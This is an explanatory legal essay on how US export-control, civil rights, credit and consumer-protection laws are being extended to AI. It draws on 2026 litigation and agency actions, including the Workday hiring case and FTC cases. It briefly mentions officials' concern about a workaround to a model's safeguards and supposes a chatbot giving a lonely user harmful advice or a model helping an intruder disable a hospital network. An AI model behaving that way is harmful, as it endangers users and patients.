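# Governing AI by extending existing law: civil rights, consumer protection, procurement and export control

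## What it means to extend an old law to a new technology

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law, which Congress wrote for goods and technology leaving the country, to restrict access to two AI models. It ordered the American developer Anthropic to keep Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to comply (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The department withdrew the order eighteen days later (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

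*Extension* means applying to AI a law that legislators wrote for another purpose, without amending it. Congress has not passed a general AI statute, so American agencies, presidents, state officials and courts often apply laws on discrimination, consumer deception, government purchasing, exports and national defence instead.

The sharpest disputes concern *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. A model can be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next without changing. Because a frontier model is general-purpose, the same model can rank job applicants, advise shoppers, write software for the army and answer questions from abroad, and American law has separate rules, agencies and case law for each of those activities.

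### How a statute becomes a rule about AI

Congress passes a statute and usually leaves the details to an agency, which writes regulations, enforces them and publishes guidance on how it interprets them. People harmed by the agency's action can then ask a court to decide whether Congress gave the agency that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces the chain of legal authority behind the June order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 empowers the Commerce Department to control sensitive exports, and under that statute the department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations let the bureau act quickly by sending an *is-informed letter*, which tells one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for named exports. Anthropic received such a letter on 12 June, and by 23 June a company called Legion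 Legaltech had sued the government over it. Commerce had sent similar letters fairly regularly to exporters of semiconductors and chip-making equipment, often as a step towards a public rule, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) found no precedent for one this broad.

Only regulations are legally binding, though guidance can look much the same on an agency's website. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a regulation must normally publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to the significant ones and give reasons for the final text. The regulation then binds both companies and the agency until the agency changes it through the same procedure. Guidance, such as a bulletin or an advisory opinion, describes how officials currently read the law, and a company that ignores it breaks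 the law only if it violates the underlying statute or regulation. An agency doesn't need public comment to issue guidance or to withdraw it, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 in a case about overtime pay for mortgage-loan officers. A new administration can therefore withdraw its predecessor's guidance in its first week. Companies tend to follow guidance anyway, because it indicates whom the agency is likely to pursue.

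Regulations last longer, though not always by much. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its "AI diffusion" rule, which would have added model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) to the list of controlled exports. By May the Trump administration had announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would stifle innovation. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the comment period, which helps explain how Commerce could do by letter in an afternoon what takes other agencies months by regulation.

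### What the courts will accept

Until 2024, an agency that stretched a statute had an advantage in court. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges first asked whether Congress had clearly settled the question. If the statute did not address it or was ambiguous, they had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if they would have read the text differently. LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024) gives the example of a Department of Energy regulation. Congress had empowered the department to set conservation standards for "small electric motors", and the department applied them to motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers objected that motors above one horsepower were too powerful to be small. The court found the word ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, and upheld the regulation.

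Six Supreme Court justices overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). They held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide for themselves whether an agency has stayed within its authority, and not to defer to the agency just because a statute is ambiguous. Judges in the motor case would now have to decide whether a three-horsepower motor is "small" on the best reading of the statute.

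Judges may still give weight to an agency's reading of a statute according to how persuasive it is, an approach that dates from the 1944 case *Skidmore v. Swift*. Historically they gave the most respect to readings that officials adopted soon after Congress passed the statute and held to ever since. A new reading that applies a decades-old law to AI is neither early nor long-held. Agency actions that courts upheld under *Chevron* remain lawful. Congress can also expressly give an agency discretion, and judges then check only that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and reasoned properly. LawAI has suggested that Congress could do this by letting the Commerce Department define "frontier model". Judges would then ask whether the department's definition fell within its discretion, not whether it was the best one. This would be a considerable advantage over a definition fixed in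 the statute, because the category changes every few months.

LawAI's analysis, published before *Loper Bright*, expected the loss of judicial deference to agencies to hurt AI policy more than most fields. Statutes older than a technology inevitably leave gaps, which agencies used to fill with the courts' deference. The Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices," for example, dates from 1938. The prediction is sound for agencies but applies less to extension as a whole. A judge who thinks the best reading of a consumer statute covers a chatbot can rule that way, and *Loper Bright* makes the judge's reading decisive. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general who sue under old statutes can win without any deference.

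Judges who apply the *major questions doctrine* look for clear authorisation from Congress when an agency or a president claims a power of great economic or political weight. A plausible reading of general words is not enough. The latest dispute over the doctrine concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute that lets the president regulate various foreign transactions in an emergency, which President Trump had used to impose tariffs. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that the Act did not authorise him to do so, because a power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to tax.

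The six justices in the majority disagreed about why. Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three relied on ordinary statutory interpretation, as the law firm Venable (2026) explains. Roberts wrote that "There is no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes" (quoted in Reason, 2026), but only three justices supported that statement, so it does not bind lower courts. The ruling still matters for AI because presidents use emergency and security statutes when they want to act quickly, and all six justices refused to find a very large power in a few general words. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and an order taking such a product off the market is open to the same objection.

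### The vocabulary of gradual change

Political scientists have studied how rules change when nobody rewrites them. In the *Introduction* to a 2005 volume on rich democracies, Streeck and Thelen criticized colleagues for understating such change or treating it as minor adjustment. Five years later, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen adopted their types of gradual change and defined four of them by what happens to the old rule.

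In *displacement*, officials remove existing rules and introduce new ones. President Trump did this in January 2025, when he revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI and signed his own within days. In *layering*, officials add new rules and keep the old ones in force. For example, New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit, and federal discrimination law still applies to those employers.

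*Drift* occurs when a rule stays the same but its effect changes because the world has changed. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the example of the American minimum wage, which loses value with inflation unless Congress raises it, so people who want it lower only have to block increases. Export law drifted too. It mainly covers the transfer of items, such as machines or source code. Once companies began to run software on their own servers and send customers only the results, foreigners could use a program without receiving it, so the same rules covered less.

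*Conversion* means using an existing rule for a purpose it was not made for, with its text unchanged. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890 to break up business trusts "in restraint of trade", and corporations then persuaded federal courts that union organising was a restraint of trade too. The June order was partly a conversion, by which officials tried to close a gap that drift had left in export law. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, and applied it to all foreign nationals everywhere.

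Extension, a broader idea than conversion, applies a law to something its drafters did not have in mind. The law's aim may stay the same, as when an agency applies a ban on job discrimination to an employer's screening software. If the aim changes, the extension is also a conversion. Both differ from ordinary interpretation, which is what the judges in the motor case were doing. Congress plainly had electric motors in mind, and the only doubt was where "small" ended. The difference between interpretation and extension is one of degree, and in much of the litigation over AI, one side calls a reading ordinary and the other calls it an invention.

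Extending a weak law can make it strong. Mahoney and Thelen, drawing on the political scientist Robert Lieberman, give the example of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Congress created the commission in 1964 as a compromise and deliberately made it weak. But its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, judges read the statute broadly, and the United States developed one of the strongest affirmative-action regimes in the world.

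Mahoney and Thelen argue that such conversions tend to happen where enforcers have wide discretion and opponents have little power to block them. If enforcers have that discretion but opponents can block the change, drift is more likely. *Loper Bright* made drift somewhat more likely in American law, because it gave companies that object to a new reading of a statute a better chance of stopping it in court. Old statutes may then remain in force but govern less of what AI companies do.

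*Path dependence* means that early choices make it harder to change course later. Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) illustrates it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends heavily on the first few draws, and the outcome may not be the best one available. Something similar could happen with AI. Companies fold AI checks into their privacy reviews, lawyers train accordingly, judges build up precedents under consumer law, and all of that loses value if Congress later starts afresh. Critics who warn of a growing "regulatory debt" have this sort of problem in mind. Mahoney and Thelen doubt that institutions lock in so firmly, and think that most of them keep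 changing in small steps.

### Whether a technology needs its own law

Lawyers had this argument earlier about the internet. In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a conference on cyberspace that a law of cyberspace made no more sense than a "law of the horse". Plenty of cases deal with horse sales, kicks, racing licences and negligent vets, but he said students learn more from courses on property, contract and tort. He advised getting the general rules right and applying them to whatever comes along. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied that the internet had something to teach, because software design governs behaviour alongside law, markets and social norms. A ban on selling pornography to children worked in shops, where the seller could see that a customer was a child. The same ban failed online in the 1990s, when websites had no way to detect this, unless lawmakers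 also dealt with the software.

Petit and De Cooman (2020), in *Models of Law and Regulation for AI*, describe a "black letter" model, in which lawyers ask which existing law fits a dispute, and an "emergent" model, in which they ask whether AI raises problems that deserve a new branch of law. In their analogy, a tailor dressing an alien can alter a suit made for humans or make a new one. Lawyers who only adapt existing law may end up with rules that don't address the actual problem, while those who always create new law may duplicate rules that already exist.

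Those who follow Easterbrook hold that existing law is enough, or nearly enough. In *No new acronyms required*, a 2026 essay for privacy professionals, Clearwater calls AI "a technology, not a discipline". Privacy, discrimination, consumer-protection and cybersecurity laws already apply to companies that use it, and Clearwater expects only narrow additions where gaps are undeniable. This approach is attractive because these laws already have enforcers, precedents and penalties, and Congress doesn't need to act before the ban on discrimination applies to a company using AI.

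Others believe that extending old law by analogy is itself misleading. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, describe an "analogy trap" in which policymakers treat AI as a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure, and each comparison reveals some harms and hides others. They point to Bitcoin, which American authorities treat as property for tax and as a commodity for market regulation. That example is weaker than it looks, because tax officials and market regulators ask different questions and can both be right. Their remedy, to regard some AI systems as a fourth kind of social actor beside people, states and enterprises, also goes far beyond what the problem they describe requires. They are more persuasive when they observe that regulators concentrate on how companies deploy and operate AI, after developers have already settled a system's design.

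On that point the two camps are largely talking about different companies. Clearwater writes for businesses that buy and deploy AI, not for those that build foundation models, the large general systems on which other products run. An employer or a lender already has legal duties, and a rejected applicant can sue. A frontier developer may build something dangerous before any customer uses it. No federal statute deals squarely with that, though a California law on large frontier developers has done so since January 2026. According to Anthropic, officials in June 2026 were worried about a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, which is a concern about what a model can do, but they used a statute that deals with where technology goes.

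## Disparate impact: anti-discrimination law applied to algorithms

An employer can break American discrimination law in two ways. *Disparate treatment* means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or age. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the employer intended.

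Software can carry out deliberate discrimination. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, sued iTutorGroup, a company that hired online English tutors, alleging that it had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company settled for $365,000. Models that learn from data are harder to deal with because they can discriminate without anyone intending it. A model trained on an employer's past hiring decisions, but never given anyone's race, may still score one group lower because it has learned to favour colleges, postcodes or unbroken work histories that are more common in another group. Disparate impact is then usually the only claim available.

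Disparate impact doctrine is much older than the algorithms it is now applied to. Duke Power, a North Carolina utility, required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. About 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men, and the company could not show that either requirement predicted job performance. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in employment, prohibited such requirements even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Congress added the doctrine to Title VII in 1991.

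### The test in numbers

Under Title VII, an applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is related to the job in question and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer does so, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its purpose with less disparity.

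Suppose 200 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and a screening tool passes 60 from group A and 30 from group B. The selection rates are 30% and 15%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives 0.5. In the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted the rule of thumb that a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have had to pass at least 48 people from group B to reach that threshold.

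The guideline is a quick first check that does not account for sample size. With 200 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than once in a thousand times. If only 20 people had applied from each group, and six and three had passed, the ratio would still be 0.5, but chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 45% of the time. Conversely, a vendor's tool that passes 30% of 20,000 people in one group and 27% of 20,000 in another has a ratio of 0.9, which is within the guideline, but the difference is almost certainly not due to chance. Courts therefore look at statistical significance as well, and a ratio above 0.8 does not protect an employer from suit.

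A low ratio also doesn't prove that the employer broke the law. If the tool checks for a licence that the job requires, and fewer people in group B hold one, the employer may well win. But an employer can't excuse a lopsided screening stage by balancing the numbers later. Connecticut once used a written test to choose supervisors, and Black candidates passed at 68% of the white rate. The state then promoted a larger share of its Black candidates than of its white candidates. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that this was no defence to claims by the candidates whom the test had eliminated. An employer that uses an automated screen before human interviews is in much the same position.

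### Who answers for a vendor's software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 after he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its recruitment software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. His lawyers argued that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and Title VII defines an employer to include its agents. Mobley did not allege that Workday was his prospective employer, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains.

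Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in northern California, accepted the theory in July 2024. At that stage she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, and under those allegations employers had delegated the rejection of candidates, a traditional part of hiring, to Workday. She contrasted this with spreadsheets and email programs, to which nobody delegates such a task. She wrote that treating software decisions differently from human ones "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". She dismissed the claims of intentional bias and let most of the disparate-impact claims go ahead, according to *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Dorrian, 2025).

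If a manager pastes 300 résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best ten, the employer is liable for the result as it would be for any other screening method. The developer's position is harder to settle under Lin's distinction between a spreadsheet and Workday's product, because the model ranks people but the developer never agreed to screen applicants. On Lin's reasoning, the developer could argue that the employer delegated nothing to it. The agent theory therefore applies much more easily to specialised hiring vendors than to the companies that build frontier models.

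In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action on Mobley's age claim, letting the plaintiffs invite other applicants over 40 to join. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, believed it was the first such certification over AI in hiring. Workday then tried to have the age claim dismissed. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets employees but not job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. A 2017 ruling from Lin's own court had held the opposite, but Workday argued that *Loper Bright* had undermined it. HR Dive (2026) reports that Lin rejected this argument in March 2026 because the 2017 ruling had not rested on deference to an agency. She also found the EEOC's long-standing view that the Act covers applicants persuasive under *Skidmore*. The case shows how an old and consistent agency reading can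 still help private plaintiffs, though a federal court in Chicago or Atlanta would have rejected this claim.

Lin denied another motion to dismiss in June 2026, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. In September the plaintiffs asked to proceed as a class, which would cover people who have not signed up. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

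### Evidence and alternatives

Workday's November filings show how hard it is to get the figures that the worked example assumed. To belong to the age collective, a person must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by one of Workday's AI features, and the company contends that there is no evidence of this for the great majority. Applicants can't easily supply that evidence, because they can't tell from a rejection email what the software did. Workday also points out that the data it handed over contains no ages, and that the plaintiffs' own expert did not analyse age. Without the ages of the applicants who passed and failed, nobody can calculate a selection rate for older applicants.

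Workday's argument that applicants had similar experiences with and without the challenged features is weaker. Most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so a tool that halved older applicants' chances would leave the typical experience unchanged. Bot Mutiny reports that, of the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 had not, and applicants described the same rejection or silence from both groups. Workday's better point is that the case involves three different features, built by two companies and configured by each customer. If Lin agrees that these differences matter, applicants could still sue one at a time, but few could afford the experts.

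Workday also told HR Dive that its AI recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That is a good defense against a claim of disparate treatment but not against one of disparate impact, because a model can reproduce a disparity through other variables. A company that never records protected characteristics can't directly check whether its model does so. Analysts can estimate race from surnames and addresses, or age from graduation dates, with some loss of accuracy.

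Federal data may also become scarcer. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing the reports in which employers disclose the make-up of their workforces. The reports cover employees but not applicants, so they cannot prove a case against a screening tool, but they can help investigators decide where to look.

Algorithms also change the search for a less discriminatory alternative. In 1971 an employer might have swapped one aptitude test for another. A developer today can train hundreds of models that predict job performance about equally well but pass different proportions of each group. A better alternative will therefore often exist, which seems to help plaintiffs. But in 1991 Congress also banned employers from adjusting test scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A developer may not add points to one group's scores, and lawyers disagree about how far it may go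 in choosing a model because of its results for that group. Under Title VII the question is also whether the *employer* refused the alternative, and an employer that rents a tool usually can't retrain it.

### Credit and the duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and lenders who refuse credit must tell the applicant the specific principal reasons in an *adverse-action notice*. Job applicants generally have no such right. Regulation B, which implements the Act, specifically addresses automated scoring, and under it a lender may not simply reply that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

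The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes that regulation, told lenders in 2022 that a model's complexity did not excuse them from explaining a refusal. If a lender can't identify the reasons, it can't lawfully use the model for that decision. In 2023 the bureau added that lenders could not tick the nearest item on its sample form if that item was not the real reason. A lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop probably has to tell them more than "purchasing history". This hardly stretches the law, since its drafters already had scoring systems in mind.

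The notice a lender sends a rejected applicant must state the principal reasons for the denial, which are hard to identify when a model uses hundreds of interacting variables. Lenders usually estimate how far each variable moved the applicant's score from a reference point, and a different reference point can produce a different list of reasons. The notice also covers only one person, so it may help an applicant correct an error, but it won't show that the lender refused similar applicants of one race more often than another.

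Massachusetts used both kinds of rule in July 2025, when its attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. Her office alleged that Earnest's model used the default rate at each applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had not tested its models for such effects. She also alleged that some refusal notices gave inaccurate reasons. Earnest agreed to test its models and set up controls over them. The settlement sets no precedent because no judge ruled on the allegations, but it is a useful guide to what a state enforcer looks for.

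### The federal pledge and the withdrawal

In April 2023 the CFPB, the EEOC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division jointly said that their existing powers applied to automated systems and promised to use those powers. Five more federal departments joined a second statement a year later. The statements created no new duties, but they showed companies where the agencies would look for violations. The EEOC followed up with advice that an employer could be liable for a tool it had bought from a vendor.

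The EEOC took its AI guidance off its website in January 2025, within days of the change of administration. On 23 April President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability to the maximum extent possible (Orrick, *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act*, 2026). Under the order, equal treatment means "equality of opportunity, not outcomes". Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the FTC stopped bringing disparate-impact claims in August 2026. All four agencies behind the 2023 statement have now turned against disparate impact, the doctrine that covers most algorithmic discrimination.

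The administration's fullest legal argument comes from the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. In June it concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII was unconstitutional. It reasoned that if employers risk a lawsuit whenever their hiring rates differ by race, their safest course is to use race in hiring to keep the rates even, which is itself racial discrimination. The office reads Title VII as prohibiting only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It would presume that selection procedures are related to the job and condemn only irrational or arbitrary ones.

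This objection is especially strong for AI, because a developer who compares hundreds of models by their racial results and picks one is paying attention to race. Former EEOC leaders responded that the Supreme Court has applied both halves of Title VII for decades without finding a conflict. The office relied heavily on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which no other justice joined, as Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* recounts. The text of the statute also supports the critics. Title VII requires the employer to demonstrate business necessity, and presuming that every test is job-related would reverse that burden. The statute also does not require proportional hiring, so the ratio of 0.5 in the worked example is lawful if the employer shows that its tool is job-related and nobody finds a better one.

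Still, the pressure that the administration describes is real, because employers act before any court rules and validating a test costs money. Clear advice on how to validate a tool would relieve that pressure. The Uniform Guidelines provide some, but in the autumn of 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a plan to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The projected effective date is January 2027, according to National Law Review, which notes that other agencies could keep using the guidelines. Employers are already unsure whether to keep testing their hiring tools for bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

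For AI, the office's insistence on intent matters more than its presumption about tests. A court would have little evidence of intent if a vendor trained its model without race data and had no wish to exclude anyone. If judges adopted the office's reading, most claims like Mobley's would fail even with flawless statistical evidence.

### What survives

The effect of the withdrawal depends on the source of each kind of liability. In employment, the source is Title VII itself. *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) notes that the June opinion does not alter the statute or private plaintiffs' right to sue, and Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says the opinion binds only the EEOC. Applicants must still file a charge with the commission before they sue, but they can go to court if it declines to act.

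In housing, disparate impact liability comes from a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that the Fair Housing Act covers it. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed to delete its disparate impact regulations and leave the question to judges. Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) explains that liability would remain, but Lehman's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (2026) points out that courts would lose the department's step-by-step test. Private plaintiffs have already used the Act against SafeRent, whose algorithm scores prospective tenants. In 2024 the company agreed to pay about $2.3 million to settle their claim that its scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic renters with housing vouchers.

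Disparate-impact law is weakest in credit. Lenders' liability for disparate impact came from Regulation B, and the CFPB removed it in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). It argued that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lacks the language about effects that courts have relied on in other statutes. Plaintiffs who sued in Washington in May reply that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, which they say covers effects too, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The bureau has the stronger purely textual argument, since the courts found disparate impact in the employment and housing statutes in broader phrases that the credit statute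 lacks. The plaintiffs' best answer is decades of consistent practice.

The plaintiffs in the first suit did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments will not finish until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Civil rights and community groups filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026). Lenders follow the rule until a court sets it aside. The Act also protects lenders who rely in good faith on an official regulation, even if a court later strikes it down, so they may never be held liable for what their models do this year. Under the rule, lenders must still give reasons for a refusal.

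People who deal with federally funded bodies have lost more protection. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, but disparate-impact liability under it existed only in agency regulations. Private plaintiffs have been unable to enforce those regulations since a 2001 Supreme Court decision. The Justice Department removed its provisions in December 2025, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Where an agency has removed its provision, nobody can use it against,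 say, a school district whose software flags far more children of one race for discipline.

State officials can fill part of the gap. In September 2026 fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). They can use state civil rights and consumer laws, as Massachusetts did. A few states have also passed statutes on algorithmic discrimination, which federal officials have attacked. An applicant's protection now depends more on where she lives.

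### A decision and a group

Even if every federal agency enforced it, disparate impact law would cover a limited set of harms. A plaintiff must show that a protected group fared worse in a decision about people, such as hiring, lending or leasing. A screening tool that wrongly rejects a third of qualified applicants in every group has no disparate impact. Nor does a tool that marks down career changers, unless they belong disproportionately to a protected group.

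Many of the dangers that people associate with frontier models do not involve a decision to accept or reject someone. A chatbot that gives a lonely user harmful advice has not turned anyone down. If a model helps an intruder shut down a hospital's network, it harms patients of every race and age without selecting among them, so their lawyers would have no selection rates to compare.

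## Unfairness, deception and defective products: consumer law applied to AI

A company can violate consumer law even if it treats all its customers the same and makes no decisions about any of them. The main federal provision, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and only the FTC can enforce it. Deception and unfairness have separate tests. Since 2025 the FTC has kept bringing AI cases about deception but has pulled back from those about unfairness.

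### False claims about a product

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress. A company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is *material*, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. If the company targets a group such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would react. The FTC need not prove that the company meant to deceive or that any particular customer believed the claim.

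Workado advertised its tool for detecting whether a person or an AI wrote a text as "98 percent" accurate. According to the FTC, the company had trained or fine-tuned the model to classify only academic writing, and independent testing on general text found it 53% accurate, barely better than guessing.

The advertisement met all three parts of the test. The figure was false, a reasonable buyer would take a percentage literally, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. If Workado had called its tool amazing, the FTC would probably have treated the claim as puffery, an exaggeration that ordinary customers do not take seriously. Under the final order, Workado may not advertise its detector's accuracy without competent and reliable evidence. The FTC did not need to know how the model worked, and it could have brought the same case over a thermometer advertised with a false accuracy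 figure.

### Harm without a lie

Under the unfairness test, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The test is narrow because the FTC used unfairness in the 1970s to attack practices it thought violated public policy, and Congress objected, as the FTC (2003) later acknowledged. The FTC (1980) then shifted the focus to injury, and Congress put the test into the statute in 1994. Speculative harm does not count, and emotional distress ordinarily does not, but a small harm to many people can be enough.

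The leading AI case concerns Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The company and its contractors built a database of tens of thousands of images, many of them low-quality, from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. When the software matched a shopper to an image, it alerted employees, who might follow the person, order them to leave or call the police.

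The FTC's (2023) complaint against Rite Aid described an image that employees in the Bronx uploaded to its facial recognition system in May 2020. It set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. Elsewhere, they called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her to a picture they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy, although its first vendor had disclaimed any guarantee of accuracy in the contract. Employees left about two thirds of alerts unresolved over one eight-month period, so nobody could count the errors.

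The FTC had strong evidence of injury. Humiliation alone might not have been enough, but employees also searched people and turned away customers who had come for medicine. Shoppers could not avoid the system, because Rite Aid did not tell them about it and discouraged employees from mentioning it.

The FTC said much less about benefits, which it dismissed in one sentence. A system that caught thieves might have reduced losses and perhaps prices, and a judge might have wanted figures on those benefits. The FTC's best answer is that it objected mainly to how Rite Aid ran the system, without tests, usable photographs or proper training, and customers gained little from those omissions. No court weighed the argument because Rite Aid settled in December 2023, though it said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations (Axios, *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition ban*, 2023).

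The FTC also alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black or Asian neighbourhoods, but its case did not depend on that claim. A system that wrongly accused shoppers of every race at the same rate would have failed the same test, so the FTC could still bring such a case after giving up disparate-impact claims.

### Rytr and tools that other people misuse

In September 2024 the FTC (2024) announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *AI and the Law*. Three others were against companies that promised customers large incomes from online shops supposedly run with AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) considered these four cases to be squarely within the FTC's tradition.

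The fifth case was against Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing assistant with 43 templates for text such as emails, song lyrics and job descriptions. One template drafted customer reviews from a few keywords, and subscribers paying $29 a month could generate an unlimited number. It was the only case in the sweep that split the commissioners, with three Democrats voting for it and two Republicans against, as Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* notes.

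The majority accused Rytr of unfairness and of supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. The second theory goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a manufacturer that put false wool labels on its clothing. The retailers knew the labels were false, but the manufacturer was still liable because it had given them the means to deceive shoppers. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any service dedicated to, or advertised as, generating reviews.

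To support the complaint, the FTC's then majority argued that the software's draft reviews contained specific details unrelated to anything the user had entered, so they would almost certainly be false for whoever posted them. The majority also argued that shoppers could not tell such reviews from real ones, and it saw little or no legitimate use for the service, National Law Review reports.

The usage figures also look bad for Rytr. The FTC's notice in the Federal Register (2024) includes a dissent in which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak cites the allegation that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 draft reviews. She objected that the period was unknown. But Rytr had offered the template for less than three and a half years, so 10,000 drafts means at least about eight a day. Even if these subscribers always asked for the maximum of three versions, each was reviewing nearly three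 things a day for years, which seems unlikely for many honest customers.

The dissenters made the strong counterargument that the FTC had not identified any published review written with Rytr. Holyoak added that a draft can help an honest customer who then corrects it. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson argued that the majority's theory would condemn the makers of pencils, printers and any other tool that someone might use to write a false advertisement. He also relied on the Supreme Court's 1984 decision that Sony was not liable for selling video recorders that some buyers used to infringe copyright.

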